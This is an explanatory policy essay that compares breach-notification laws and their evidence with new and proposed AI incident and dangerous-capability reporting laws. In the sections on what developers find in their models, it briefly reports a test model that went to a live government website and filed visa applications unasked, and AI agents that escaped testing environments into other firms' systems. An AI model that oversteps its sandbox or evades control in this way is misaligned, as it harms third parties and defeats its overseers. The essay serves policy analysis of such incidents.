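# Should AI developers have to report dangerous capabilities the way companies report data breaches?

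## How breach notification works and what AI developers would report

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell the people affected, a regulator or both when outsiders get hold of personal data it holds. California enacted the first one in 2002, and every American state and the European Union now have one. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted similar reporting duties for the companies that build the most capable AI models, the EU's own duties have taken effect, and members of Congress have introduced bills.

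Breach notification is only a partial match for AI. A retailer reports something that happened to it, but an AI developer may have suffered nothing and still know from its own tests that a model it built could help someone attack a power grid. Most of the new AI laws rely on event triggers, which require developers to report occurrences such as the theft of a model, a loss of control or an injury. A capability trigger would also require them to report the discovery of a dangerous ability, even if nothing has happened yet. Anyone drafting or judging such a rule will repeatedly face choices that legislators faced when they wrote breach laws twenty years ago.

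### A stolen customer database

A hypothetical shoe retailer has 60,000 online customers in several states. In March a thief logs in to its server with a former employee's password, which the retailer never cancelled, and copies customers' names, home addresses and payment card details. This theft is the exposure, but the retailer has no duty to notify anyone yet because nobody there knows about it.

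In May, a bank notices fraudulent charges on cards whose owners all shopped at the same site, and it calls the retailer. Staff search the server logs and discover the March login. Under most breach laws, the period for giving notice starts around this point, though lawyers can argue about how much a company has to know first.

Next the retailer assesses the risk by working out what the thief took, whose data it was and what a criminal could do with it. California's duty to notify applies to unencrypted personal information that an unauthorised person has acquired or probably acquired, according to *California SB 1386*, a summary of the law by California State University, Bakersfield. If the retailer had encrypted the table and kept the key safe, it could stop here. Some states, such as Alabama, require notice only if the breach is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm, so a company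 there can investigate, conclude that its customers face little danger and notify nobody. The company makes this judgement itself, despite its obvious interest in the outcome.

Our retailer has lost usable card details, so it sends customers letters explaining what happened, which data the thief has, and that they should replace the card and check their statements. Often a public official is notified too. Newman (2018), in *Key Features of New Data Breach Notification Laws*, noted that Alabama and South Dakota require a company to inform the state's attorney general once the number of affected residents passes a threshold, which in Alabama is 1,000. Police can have the letters delayed if sending them would impede a criminal investigation, as CSUB notes of the California law. If a hosting firm had been storing the database for the retailer, it would have to notify the retailer, which would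 then write to the customers.

The last element is the penalty, which under a pure notification law applies only to failing to give notice on time. A retailer that writes to everybody on time has met its duty even if its security was dreadful. Anyone who wants to hold it to account for the uncancelled password has to use some other law, such as negligence or consumer protection. If the retailer delays notification, Alabama can fine it up to $5,000 for each day of delay. In the EU, the maximum fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

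### From one state to all of them

California's law, Senate Bill 1386, followed a breach of the state's own records. In the spring of 2002, intruders got into a state data centre that held payroll records on about 265,000 public employees, including legislators, and the state took weeks to tell them. The law took effect on 1 July 2003. It applies to state agencies and to any person or business that does business in California and owns or licenses computerised personal data, so a company in Georgia with customers in Los Angeles has to comply.

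The case of ChoicePoint, a data broker based near Atlanta, soon demonstrated this. The company found that it had sold the records of roughly 145,000 people to fraudsters posing as small businesses. In early 2005 it notified about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to notify anyone. Attorneys general in other states asked why their residents had not been told, and ChoicePoint then notified the rest. By the end of 2006 most state legislatures had passed notification laws, and Alabama became the last to do so in 2018. James Dempsey, who teaches at Berkeley's law school, notes that Washington, D.C., and three overseas territories have such laws too, and considers the result effectively a nationwide rule. But Newman found that companies' obligations varied widely from state to state, so a retailer with customers in every state has to check each statute or follow the strictest.

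In Europe, a single regulation, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has governed breach notification since May 2018. Under Article 33, a company must tell the data protection regulator about a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high. If the thief had copied only email addresses and shoe sizes, our retailer would probably have to tell the regulator but not its customers. Because the thief took card details, it would have to tell both.

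Two smaller provisions of the GDPR let the regulator check a company's own assessment of a breach, which the Alabama rule leaves largely to the company. The company must keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report, so that the regulator can later review those decisions. If the company has not told its customers about a breach, the regulator can assess the facts and order it to do so. These provisions also show that a legislature can require a company to report fully to an official while telling the public less, or nothing. That option is important when the report would describe a method of causing harm.

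### What the notice is for

Breach laws have two purposes. One is to let people protect themselves. A customer who knows that a thief has her card number can cancel the card. If she knows her Social Security number has leaked, she can freeze her credit before somebody borrows in her name.

The other purpose is to make companies spend money on security. When a company can keep a breach secret, its customers bear most of the cost and never learn where the fraud came from. Compulsory disclosure shifts some of that cost back to the company, which has to pay for notification letters and a call centre, may face lawsuits, and loses some customers. Managers who expect these costs should invest more in preventing breaches, a prediction economists have since tried to test.

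A breach notice helps customers protect themselves only if it reaches the right people quickly and contains information they can act on. But having to disclose breaches would still give a company a reason to invest in security even if no customer read the notice, as long as disclosure hurt the company.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, gives a third reason for reporting. According to its findings, timely reports keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and let the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. Developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, and the state itself takes the protective step. This finding is in some tension with the rest of the statute, because it concerns emerging capabilities,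 while most of the events developers must report are harms that have already occurred.

### What developers find in their models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators tend to go by the amount of computing used to train the model instead. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including both the original training run and any fine-tuning the developer does afterwards.

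AI models acquire their abilities during training, and some of those abilities surprise their developers. Developers therefore have to test what a model can do, usually through capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether it can perform a particular task. For example, an evaluator might build a replica of a company's computer network, put a file on the best-protected machine, give the model an ordinary office worker's login and see how far it gets. If the model retrieves the file in nine attempts out of ten, it clearly has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better tools or instructions.

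Some of these tests turn up a dangerous capability, meaning something the model can do that could materially help cause severe harm. Suppose the same model then finds unknown flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants and, within a few hours, combines them into a working attack. No real plant has been affected, and the developer has only a test result. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill usually known as H.R. 9477, is unusual because it would make such a finding reportable in itself.

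An alignment failure is a different sort of discovery, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user, for example by deceiving them or evading their control. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a harmless case. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had stayed secure. Anthropic reported the episode to the government voluntarily.

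Filling in a visa form takes no dangerous capability, but the model went somewhere nobody had sent it. The model in the replica network breaks in because the evaluator told it to, yet the same ability could threaten a water plant. A reporting rule meant to cover both cases has to include both disobedience and dangerous capabilities, because a definition based on only one would miss the other case.

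The worst incidents combine the two. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that broke out of testing environments and got into other companies' systems. It also notes that the public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, and AI firms and breached companies that chose to disclose them. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting by then.

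### Who has to report, and under which law

Six laws and bills supply most of the material for comparison.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that train, or start to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
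| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations; the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance | Duties in force since August 2025; European Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates | Bill; last recorded action is referral to a House committee, 25 June 2026 |
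| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending | Bill; last recorded action is referral to House committees, 23 July 2026; revised text due |

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as a group, and they are similar. New York has already opened registration for the developers its law covers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Only California's law requires anyone to report until the other two take effect in January.

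SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its size. Those with more than $500 million in revenue have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework and sending the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

The FRONTIER Act has a more elaborate set of tiers. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a "large" frontier developer had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said the spending test was meant to spare startups, in a statement accompanying the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But because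 a developer must meet both tests to count as large, a laboratory that spends billions on research and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would have to report incidents but would not need an annual audit. Such companies may well do most of their risky work before they have a product.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so a model trained with well under 10²⁶ operations may match one that was alarming at 10²⁶ a few years earlier. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower.

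H.R. 9477, sponsored by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, sets no numerical threshold. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds", with particular weight on whether a model can do the things that the bill makes reportable. The Secretary could also cover a company that modifies another developer's model until it crosses a threshold. Of all the coverage rules, this one is tied most closely to the danger. But the Secretary needs to know what a developer's models can do before designating it, and until reports come in, usually only the developer knows. A rough computing threshold would avoid this problem by covering developers provisionally, with capability then determining what they have to report.

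Neither bill has got far. LegiScan, a legislation tracker, lists Moran as the only sponsor in its July record, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act seems to have better prospects, with three sponsors from each party listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released earlier in the year. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later. The tiers in the July bill may therefore change.

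If it passed in its July form, the FRONTIER Act would also affect the entries in the top half of the table, because it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause targets. Congress never imposed such a bar on state breach laws, which is why the ChoicePoint episode could spread California's rule across the country.

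Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer took the other side of that argument in their outline of a SAFE AI Act, also released on 19 November. It includes mandatory incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States would therefore be free to go further. The sponsors are still taking advice on the bill's text.

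Two weaker proposals are also under discussion. Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would collect and track reports of AI flaws.

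The White House has acted without waiting for Congress. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents.

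## Whether breach notification laws improved security

Breach notification laws probably reduced identity theft by a few per cent and made companies slightly more careful with data. They also gave the public a record of breaches that nobody had before. This last effect is not seriously disputed, but some economists have looked for the other two and found nothing.

Each effect needs its own evidence because a law can achieve one without the others. If every customer of the shoe retailer cancels her card in time, identity theft falls even though the retailer's security is no better. Encrypting its records would improve the retailer's security, but if the next thief can't read what he steals, the retailer sends no notice and the public doesn't learn of the theft.

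### Comparing states that acted in different years

American states passed similar breach notification laws in different years, which gives economists something close to an experiment. Identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rose from about 154,000 in 2002 to 248,000 in 2005, when most states still had no law, so comparing one state before and after its law would make almost any law look harmful.

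The usual remedy is to compare the change in a state that passed a law with the change in one that did not. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) gives a simple example. In Colorado, which adopted a law, reports fell by 3.5 per 100,000 people, from 92.5 in 2006 to 89 in 2007. In New Mexico, which had no law, they rose by 4.5, from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado's reports would otherwise have risen by the same amount as New Mexico's, its law prevented 8 reports per 100,000 people. The estimate depends on this condition, which economists call the parallel trends assumption.

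Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, tested whether identity theft reports to the FTC fell after states' breach notification laws took effect. They used half-yearly data from 2002 to 2006 for every state and Washington, D.C. Their regression adjusted for each state's usual level of identity theft, nationwide changes from one half-year to the next, unemployment, income, population and other credit laws. They found no significant effect. The estimated drop was a few reports per ten million people every six months, compared with a state average of about 3,000.

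Three years later, the same economists reported a different result. The published article, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), reported that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. In a working version that covers the same years, 2002 to 2009, Romanosky and colleagues estimated the reduction at 5.7 per cent and explained the method in detail.

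The three extra years of data seem to explain most of the change. In the 2008 draft, a law was in force in only 14 per cent of the observations, and most of those laws were less than two years old. In the later data, the share was 38 per cent. The economists also dropped some control variables and measured proportional changes in theft instead of changes per 100,000 people. But they had already tried a proportional measure in 2008, and it made little difference.

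The two results, "no effect" and "6.1 per cent", are also closer than they look, and together are roughly consistent with a reduction of between zero and a tenth. The margin of error in the 2008 draft runs from roughly a 4 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent increase. When Romanosky and colleagues measured the later data per 100,000 people, as they had in 2008, the reduction was about 4 per cent and only marginally significant. Their 5.7 per cent estimate comes from the proportional measure, which fits the data better, and its margin of error runs from 1.7 to 9.8 per cent.

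They also checked for ways the comparison could mislead. If states with severe identity theft had passed laws sooner, trends already under way might have been mistaken for effects of the laws. But Arizona, Nevada and Texas, which had the highest rates, acted no faster than other states as a group. Notices might also make people more alert to identity theft and so more likely to report it, which would hide part of the benefit. The economists used mentions of "identity theft" in two newspapers per state as a rough measure of awareness, and the result held when they accounted for it.

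The effect may not have lasted. Identity theft was about 3 per cent lower a year after a law took effect, but no significant change was detected after six months, or from eighteen months onwards. One possible explanation is that people paid attention to the first notices and then stopped. If so, the average effect over the first few years is a poor guide to a notification law's effect after twenty.

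### How many thefts the laws prevented

If a state receives 5,000 identity theft reports a year, slightly above the average for the period, a 6.1 per cent reduction would mean 305 fewer. But the 2011 article describes a reduction in theft caused by data breaches, and it attributes at most 35 per cent of thefts with a known cause to breaches at companies. On that reading, the reduction would apply to at most 1,750 of the state's reports and prevent no more than 107 thefts.

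The larger number fits the calculation better. The regression covers all reported thefts, whatever their cause, and Romanosky and colleagues estimated the savings by applying their 5.7 per cent to the full national average of 238,791 reports a year. That gives about 13,600 thefts avoided and, at $6,383 stolen per victim, a saving of $87 million a year. But a notification law can only prevent thefts that start with a breach. If it prevented 305 of our state's 1,750 breach-related thefts, it reduced them by 17 per cent, which is a large effect for a notification letter.

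Nobody knows how many identity thefts start with a breach. In a telephone survey for the FTC, 12 per cent of victims traced the theft to their dealings with a company and 56 per cent had no idea how it happened, so the true share could be anywhere between 12 and 68 per cent, according to the 2008 draft. The estimated 305 prevented thefts would be about a tenth of all the thefts that breaches caused in our state if the share were 68 per cent, but half of them if it were 12 per cent, which would make the estimate hard to believe.

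Victims also report only a small share of identity thefts. One survey estimated that 8.9 million Americans were victims in 2005, about 36 for every report the FTC received. If unreported thefts fell in the same proportion as reported ones, the annual saving was about $3.2 billion instead of $87 million. The data cannot show whether they did, so any dollar estimate of these laws' benefit rests mostly on an assumption about unreported thefts.

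### Laws that arrived close together

Twenty-seven states adopted laws in 2005 and 2006, and by the end of 2009 only Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi, New Mexico and South Dakota had none. Those five states are a weak comparison group for California or New York, so much of the regression compares states that adopted laws early with states that adopted them late. If the effects of the early laws are still growing, this comparison understates the effects of the later ones. Kesari notes that economists now consider this a serious drawback of the method.

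Notification laws also affected people in other states. After the ChoicePoint breach, people across the country received letters, although only California's law required any. An Alabama resident who froze her credit because of such a letter counts in the data as unprotected by any law. If a national retailer improves its security everywhere because of one state's law, its customers in states without a law also count as unprotected. These spillovers shrink the measured difference between states, so the laws may have done more good than the estimates suggest.

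Kesari tried to find better comparisons by applying staggered synthetic control to annual FTC reports from 2000 to 2020. To judge Massachusetts's law, for example, the method takes a weighted average of states that had no such law, with weights chosen to match Massachusetts's identity theft rate as closely as possible in the years before the law. The estimated effect is the gap between Massachusetts's actual rate and that average after the law takes effect. The staggered version does this for many states whose laws started on different dates, and balances a close fit for each state against a close fit for the average across those states.

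This method avoids assuming that any one neighbouring state would have followed the same trend. It does not prevent a law's effects from spilling over into other states. It also needs several years of data from before each law, so the estimates exclude California's 2003 law, the most influential of all.

### Which provisions seem to matter

Kesari's main contribution is to estimate the effect of each provision of the laws separately. The figures are average changes in identity theft reports after states adopted the provision.

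| Provision | Change per 100,000 people | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach notification law | −4.50 | −5.6% |
| Notice to the attorney general or another state regulator | −10.67 | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −10.43 | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for telling customers | −7.88 | −9.3% |
| Customers may sue | −3.66 | −3.4% |
| Notice required if the thief also took the encryption key | −15.65 | −11.5% |
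| Notice required even if the company finds little risk of harm | +5.15 | +4.9% |

The first row is close to the 2011 estimate. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the methods differ, though both estimates rely on FTC reports. But Kesari gives no margins of error for these averages, so they don't show whether 9.6 per cent is statistically different from 7.7, or 3.4 from zero. Kesari does not rely on the first row either, and writes elsewhere in the article that there is little evidence that basic notification had any effect.

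States also tend to adopt provisions together. Alabama's 2018 law, which came too late for most of these estimates, introduced notice to the attorney general, a harm threshold and daily fines. When provisions start on the same day, researchers using this method may attribute one provision's effect to another.

The result for notice to regulators is the most useful for drafting AI laws, which mostly send reports to officials. Sullivan and Maniff, who compared state provisions using ordinary regression on data up to 2015, also found less identity theft where companies had to notify regulators and credit agencies. An attorney general can seek a court order, make a company compensate customers or join other states in a case, as happened when Uber paid $148 million over a breach. An official without such powers might achieve much less, though Kesari's method cannot show which of them mattered,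 or whether the credit agencies did more by offering to freeze people's credit.

Letting customers sue had a smaller estimated effect. Reports fell by 3.4 per cent on average where customers had that right, although they rose in Maryland, Louisiana and South Carolina. The right to sue may not deter companies much, because courts generally dismiss claims from people who are anxious about a breach but have not yet lost money. Kesari did not test whether larger fines help.

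The evidence is most confusing on the harm threshold, which lets companies stay silent about breaches they judge harmless. Identity theft reports rose by 4.9 per cent in states without this exception, which is surprising because companies might be expected to abuse it. Kesari suggests that the exception helps because companies have to investigate before they can use it, and because the chance to avoid sending an embarrassing letter gives them a reason to improve security. Extra notices may instead prompt more people to report thefts, though Kesari finds little support for that. Sullivan and Maniff found the opposite result, with more identity theft where companies had the exception. They also disagree with Kesari about deadlines and encryption rules.

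A legislator should not rely heavily on either finding. Kesari's $345 million estimate of the cost of the missing exception also looks like a mistake. The formula behind the other dollar figures gives about $117 million for an increase of 5.15 reports.

### Whether companies protected data better

The largest effect in Kesari's table comes from a rule in some states clarifying that encryption does not excuse a company from giving notice if the thief also took the key. California's legislators hoped that tightening their rule would lead more companies to encrypt. In a 2011 study, Miller and Tucker found that hospitals encrypted more patient data in states whose breach laws exempted encrypted records. Companies seem to respond when a law names a precaution that exempts them from giving notice.

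General improvements are harder to find. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, looked for them in the software that runs companies' websites. When a browser requests a page, the server usually sends back the name and version of its software, and the Internet Archive has stored these responses for years. Murciano-Goroff collected them for 213,810 American companies and calculated the age of each company's software in months. Old versions often contain security holes that hackers know about, so updating late is risky.

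To isolate the effect of California's law, Murciano-Goroff compared businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, grocers and nursing homes, in California and in states that do not border it. Such businesses outside California have few Californian customers and so little reason to respond to the law. After the law, the Californian businesses ran software about 1.7 per cent newer than they otherwise would have, or roughly ten days newer. The paper's abstract gives a range of 1.8 to 2.8 per cent. For companies with the most popular websites, the difference was about a month.

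Making software ten days newer improves security very little. In Murciano-Goroff's data, a busy health-care website with one-month-old software had about a 1.0 per cent chance of a publicly reported hack in a year, against 1.4 per cent with year-old software. If that relationship holds, making the software 1.7 per cent newer on 100,000 such sites with year-old software would cut the number of hacks from about 1,400 a year to 1,396. Even this small reduction assumes that old software causes the hacks, but it may only be a sign of a careless company.

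But updating a web server is only one of many precautions. A restaurant chain might have responded to the new law by deleting old customer records or training its staff, and its server's replies would show neither. The comparison also includes only one state with a law, so other changes for Californian businesses in 2003 could have affected the result. The study does rule out a general rush to keep servers up to date.

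Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler measured this more directly by counting breaches, and found that state laws did not reduce them. Their counts came from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that compiles disclosed breaches. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, gives reasons to expect this result. The incentive to invest in security may be weak, companies can insure themselves against the cost of a breach, and they struggle to tell which business partners protect data well.

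A notification law changes how many breaches become known, as well as possibly changing how many occur. Suppose companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year and disclose 40 of them. A new law cuts breaches to 80 and leads companies to disclose 60. The disclosed count rises by half even though breaches fall by a fifth. Similarly, a flat count could mean that security improved or that it didn't. Romanosky and colleagues avoided breach counts for this reason.

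Greenwood and Vaaler's second result is harder to dismiss because it concerns identity theft reports, which people file with the FTC whether or not a company has disclosed a breach. According to Kesari, they found no effect on these reports either. Their study and the 2008 draft thus found no reduction in identity theft, while two other studies found a reduction of about 6 per cent, which is near the limit of what this data can detect.

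### What disclosure costs a company

The theory that disclosure improves security assumes that disclosing a breach hurts the company. In a 2006 study that Romanosky and colleagues cite, Acquisti, Friedman and Telang found that a company's share price fell by 0.6 per cent on the day it disclosed a privacy breach but soon recovered. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $60 million in market value for a few days. TJX, the owner of the retailer T.J. Maxx, reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records that it disclosed in early 2007. A year later, its quarterly profit was up 47 per cent.

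A small fall in the share price can still change what managers do. When American factories first had to publish their toxic emissions, the share prices of polluting companies fell by only about 0.3 per cent on the day of publication. Konar and Cohen found that the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions the most. But a factory can choose to emit less and has to publish a new figure every year, whereas a retailer may spend heavily on security and still suffer a breach, or spend nothing and never have to disclose anything.

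Customers could punish a breached company more harshly than investors do. Rahul Telang, one of the three economists who produced the 6.1 per cent estimate, tested this with two co-authors in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024). They studied the theft of 56 million card numbers from the hardware chain Home Depot, which became public in September 2014. A large bank gave them records of its customers' debit card purchases at 302 stores over 20 weeks.

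The breach affected every Home Depot store at the same moment, so Hydari and colleagues had no unaffected stores to use for comparison. Instead, they compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with the 114 that did not. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's, where switching was easier. They found no difference, and changing the three-mile limit to anything from one mile to six did not alter the result.

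The sales estimate is imprecise, however. The best guess is no change, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 16 per cent, which any retailer would notice, to a rise of about 19 per cent. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and rules out a relative drop of more than about 5 per cent. The study design would also miss customers who stayed away from both kinds of store equally.

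Hydari and colleagues conclude that the laws may be ineffective. That goes further than their evidence, which covers one retailer over about ten weeks and does not compare places with and without a law. They also cite a 2018 study by Janakiraman and colleagues of a retailer whose breach affected only one of its sales channels. Customers who had used that channel spent less there, but many moved to the retailer's other channels, and the effect faded. Home Depot's warning to investors after its breach listed lawsuits, liabilities and repairs, but not lost customers. If managers elsewhere think the same way, they worry more about the legal costs that follow a notice than about the notice itself.

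### What people do with a notice

Most people who receive a breach notice do very little. ChoicePoint offered free credit monitoring to 163,000 people, and fewer than 10 per cent accepted. In the FTC's survey, 44 per cent of identity theft victims said they had ignored breach letters. According to Kesari, between 9 and 30 per cent of people accept such services when a company offers them.

These figures allow a rough check on the estimates of identity theft. Suppose breaches cause 35 per cent of thefts and monitoring fully protects everybody who accepts it. Notices would then prevent 3.5 per cent of all thefts if 10 per cent of people accepted, and 10.5 per cent if 30 per cent did. Customers' own efforts could therefore produce a reduction of around 6 per cent, but only on generous assumptions, because monitoring usually detects fraud after it has begun. Either some people protect themselves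 in ways not counted in the acceptance figures, such as cancelling a card, or part of the reduction came from companies, banks and regulators.

The letters themselves are part of the problem. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2007 study which found that very few letters specified which data the company had lost or gave a contact for help. Customers may also have received several such letters before and come to no harm. Kesari suggests enrolling people in protection automatically and letting them opt out, so that the benefit no longer depends on anyone reading the letter.

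Some people do change their behaviour, but in ways that do not help the company. In a working paper that Kesari cites, Strahilevitz and Liu found that shoppers switched from credit cards to cash for a while and put off some purchases after a local breach announcement. This may protect them from fraud, but it also inconveniences them.

### A public record of breaches

Before the laws, a breach usually became public only if the company chose to disclose it or somebody else found out. Between 2005 and early 2012, the public learned of more than 2,676 breaches involving 535 million records, according to Congressional Research Service figures reported by The Journalist's Resource. Murciano-Goroff's link between old software and hacking and Greenwood and Vaaler's finding that the laws do not work both depend on this record.

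People have learned things about breaches from the record that no single company could have known. Romanosky and colleagues' 2008 draft used a list of 773 American breaches from 2002 to 2007, in which businesses and educational institutions each accounted for 246. But the average business breach exposed about 850,000 records, compared with about 24,000 for the average educational one, a difference that would matter to a regulator with limited staff.

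The breach data includes only disclosed breaches, so it misses those that companies judged harmless, kept quiet about or never noticed. Home Depot apparently didn't know that thieves had been collecting its customers' card numbers for months until the journalist Brian Krebs reported it. Some data is also hard to get. Kesari lists only six states whose attorneys general post the notices online. The FTC does not open its full complaints database to researchers, so Kesari had to extract the figures from published PDFs, and Romanosky and colleagues had to file a freedom of information request for monthly data.

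A 2008 proposal recommended that every company report its breaches to a single body, which would make the data available to policymakers, researchers and consumers. Legislators writing AI reporting laws could set up such a body from the start. If it recorded when each incident happened, how the developer found it and when the report arrived, researchers would be better able to tell a rise in incidents from a rise in reporting.

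## How a discovered capability differs from a data breach

A dangerous capability resembles a data breach only to a limited extent, so the evidence on breach laws applies only partly to AI. Two older American laws, one on chemicals and one on consumer products, fit discovered capabilities better because they require companies to report hazards as well as injuries. But companies have often failed to report hazards despite these laws, and regulators have sometimes done little with the reports they received.

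### Comparing the two

A breach is usually over by the time anyone reports it. The shoe retailer can find out when the thief logged in and what he copied, and after it notifies its customers, it has little left to report. The model that can attack water-treatment plants will still have that ability next month, and so will every copy of it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough hardware can use to run it, the developer can't take the ability back. The developer therefore needs to report again if further tests show that the ability is greater than it thought, if it finds a way to block the ability, or if it gives more people access to the model.

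Capabilities come in degrees, whereas in a data breach, a thief either copied the card numbers or didn't. A model might complete an attack in one of fifty attempts in January and twenty of fifty in June, and legislators have to decide which of those results a developer must report. That decision, unlike one about a breach, depends partly on what people can do without the model, because an ability adds little danger if a novice could get just as far with a search engine.

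The retailer knows who its 60,000 customers are, and each of them can cancel a card. An attack on a water plant would endanger everybody who drinks the water, but the developer doesn't know which plant an attacker might choose, and householders could do nothing useful with a letter. The makers of the flawed software, the plants that run it and the government need the notice. One of the main purposes of breach notification, helping individuals protect themselves, therefore mostly doesn't apply. The incentive to invest in safety may weaken too, because a developer that reports to an official in confidence avoids the damaging publicity that was meant to create it. That incentive may not disappear, since identity theft seems to have fallen further in states that made companies notify a regulator.

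A thief learns nothing new from a breach notice, but a notice that a particular model can find flaws in water-plant software would show would-be attackers which model to try. Any detail that helps an engineer repair a flaw could also help an attacker exploit it. The need to separate what officials learn from what the public learns would therefore be even greater under an AI law than under the GDPR.

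Finally, a dangerous capability can also be useful, whereas customers gain nothing when a thief copies their card numbers. A water plant's engineers, for example, could use a tool that finds flaws in their software. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that AI of this kind could help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders find and repair flaws faster than attackers can use them. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers had a drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules it could find. The system produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. A developer that reports such a capability has not necessarily done anything wrong, and a law that automatically forced the developer to withdraw the model would also stop people from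 using it to find medicines.

### Why capabilities surface after release

Customers often get more out of a model than its developer did in testing. Suppose a developer puts a model in the replica company network with a one-line instruction, and it fails all fifty attempts. The developer releases the model, and a customer then discovers that it does much better if the prompt tells it to write a plan, check each step and start again after a mistake. The model had the ability all along, and the developer's test missed it.

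Another customer connects the same model to a program that scans networks for open entry points, and gives the model a file for recording the passwords it finds. If the model had been failing because it lost track of passwords, it may now succeed. Customers can also run many copies at once, or pay for thousands of attempts where the testers paid for fifty.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the model itself. A security company might fine-tune a model on records of past break-ins and end up with a model that is better at attacking networks than the one the developer tested. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that companies adapting a model can create new risks without meaning to, such as by damaging its safety features. A model that used to refuse to attack a network may then do so.

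Outsiders also know things the developer's staff don't. A water engineer who tries the model on a control system may find a capability that no evaluator thought to look for, because none of them had worked in a treatment plant.

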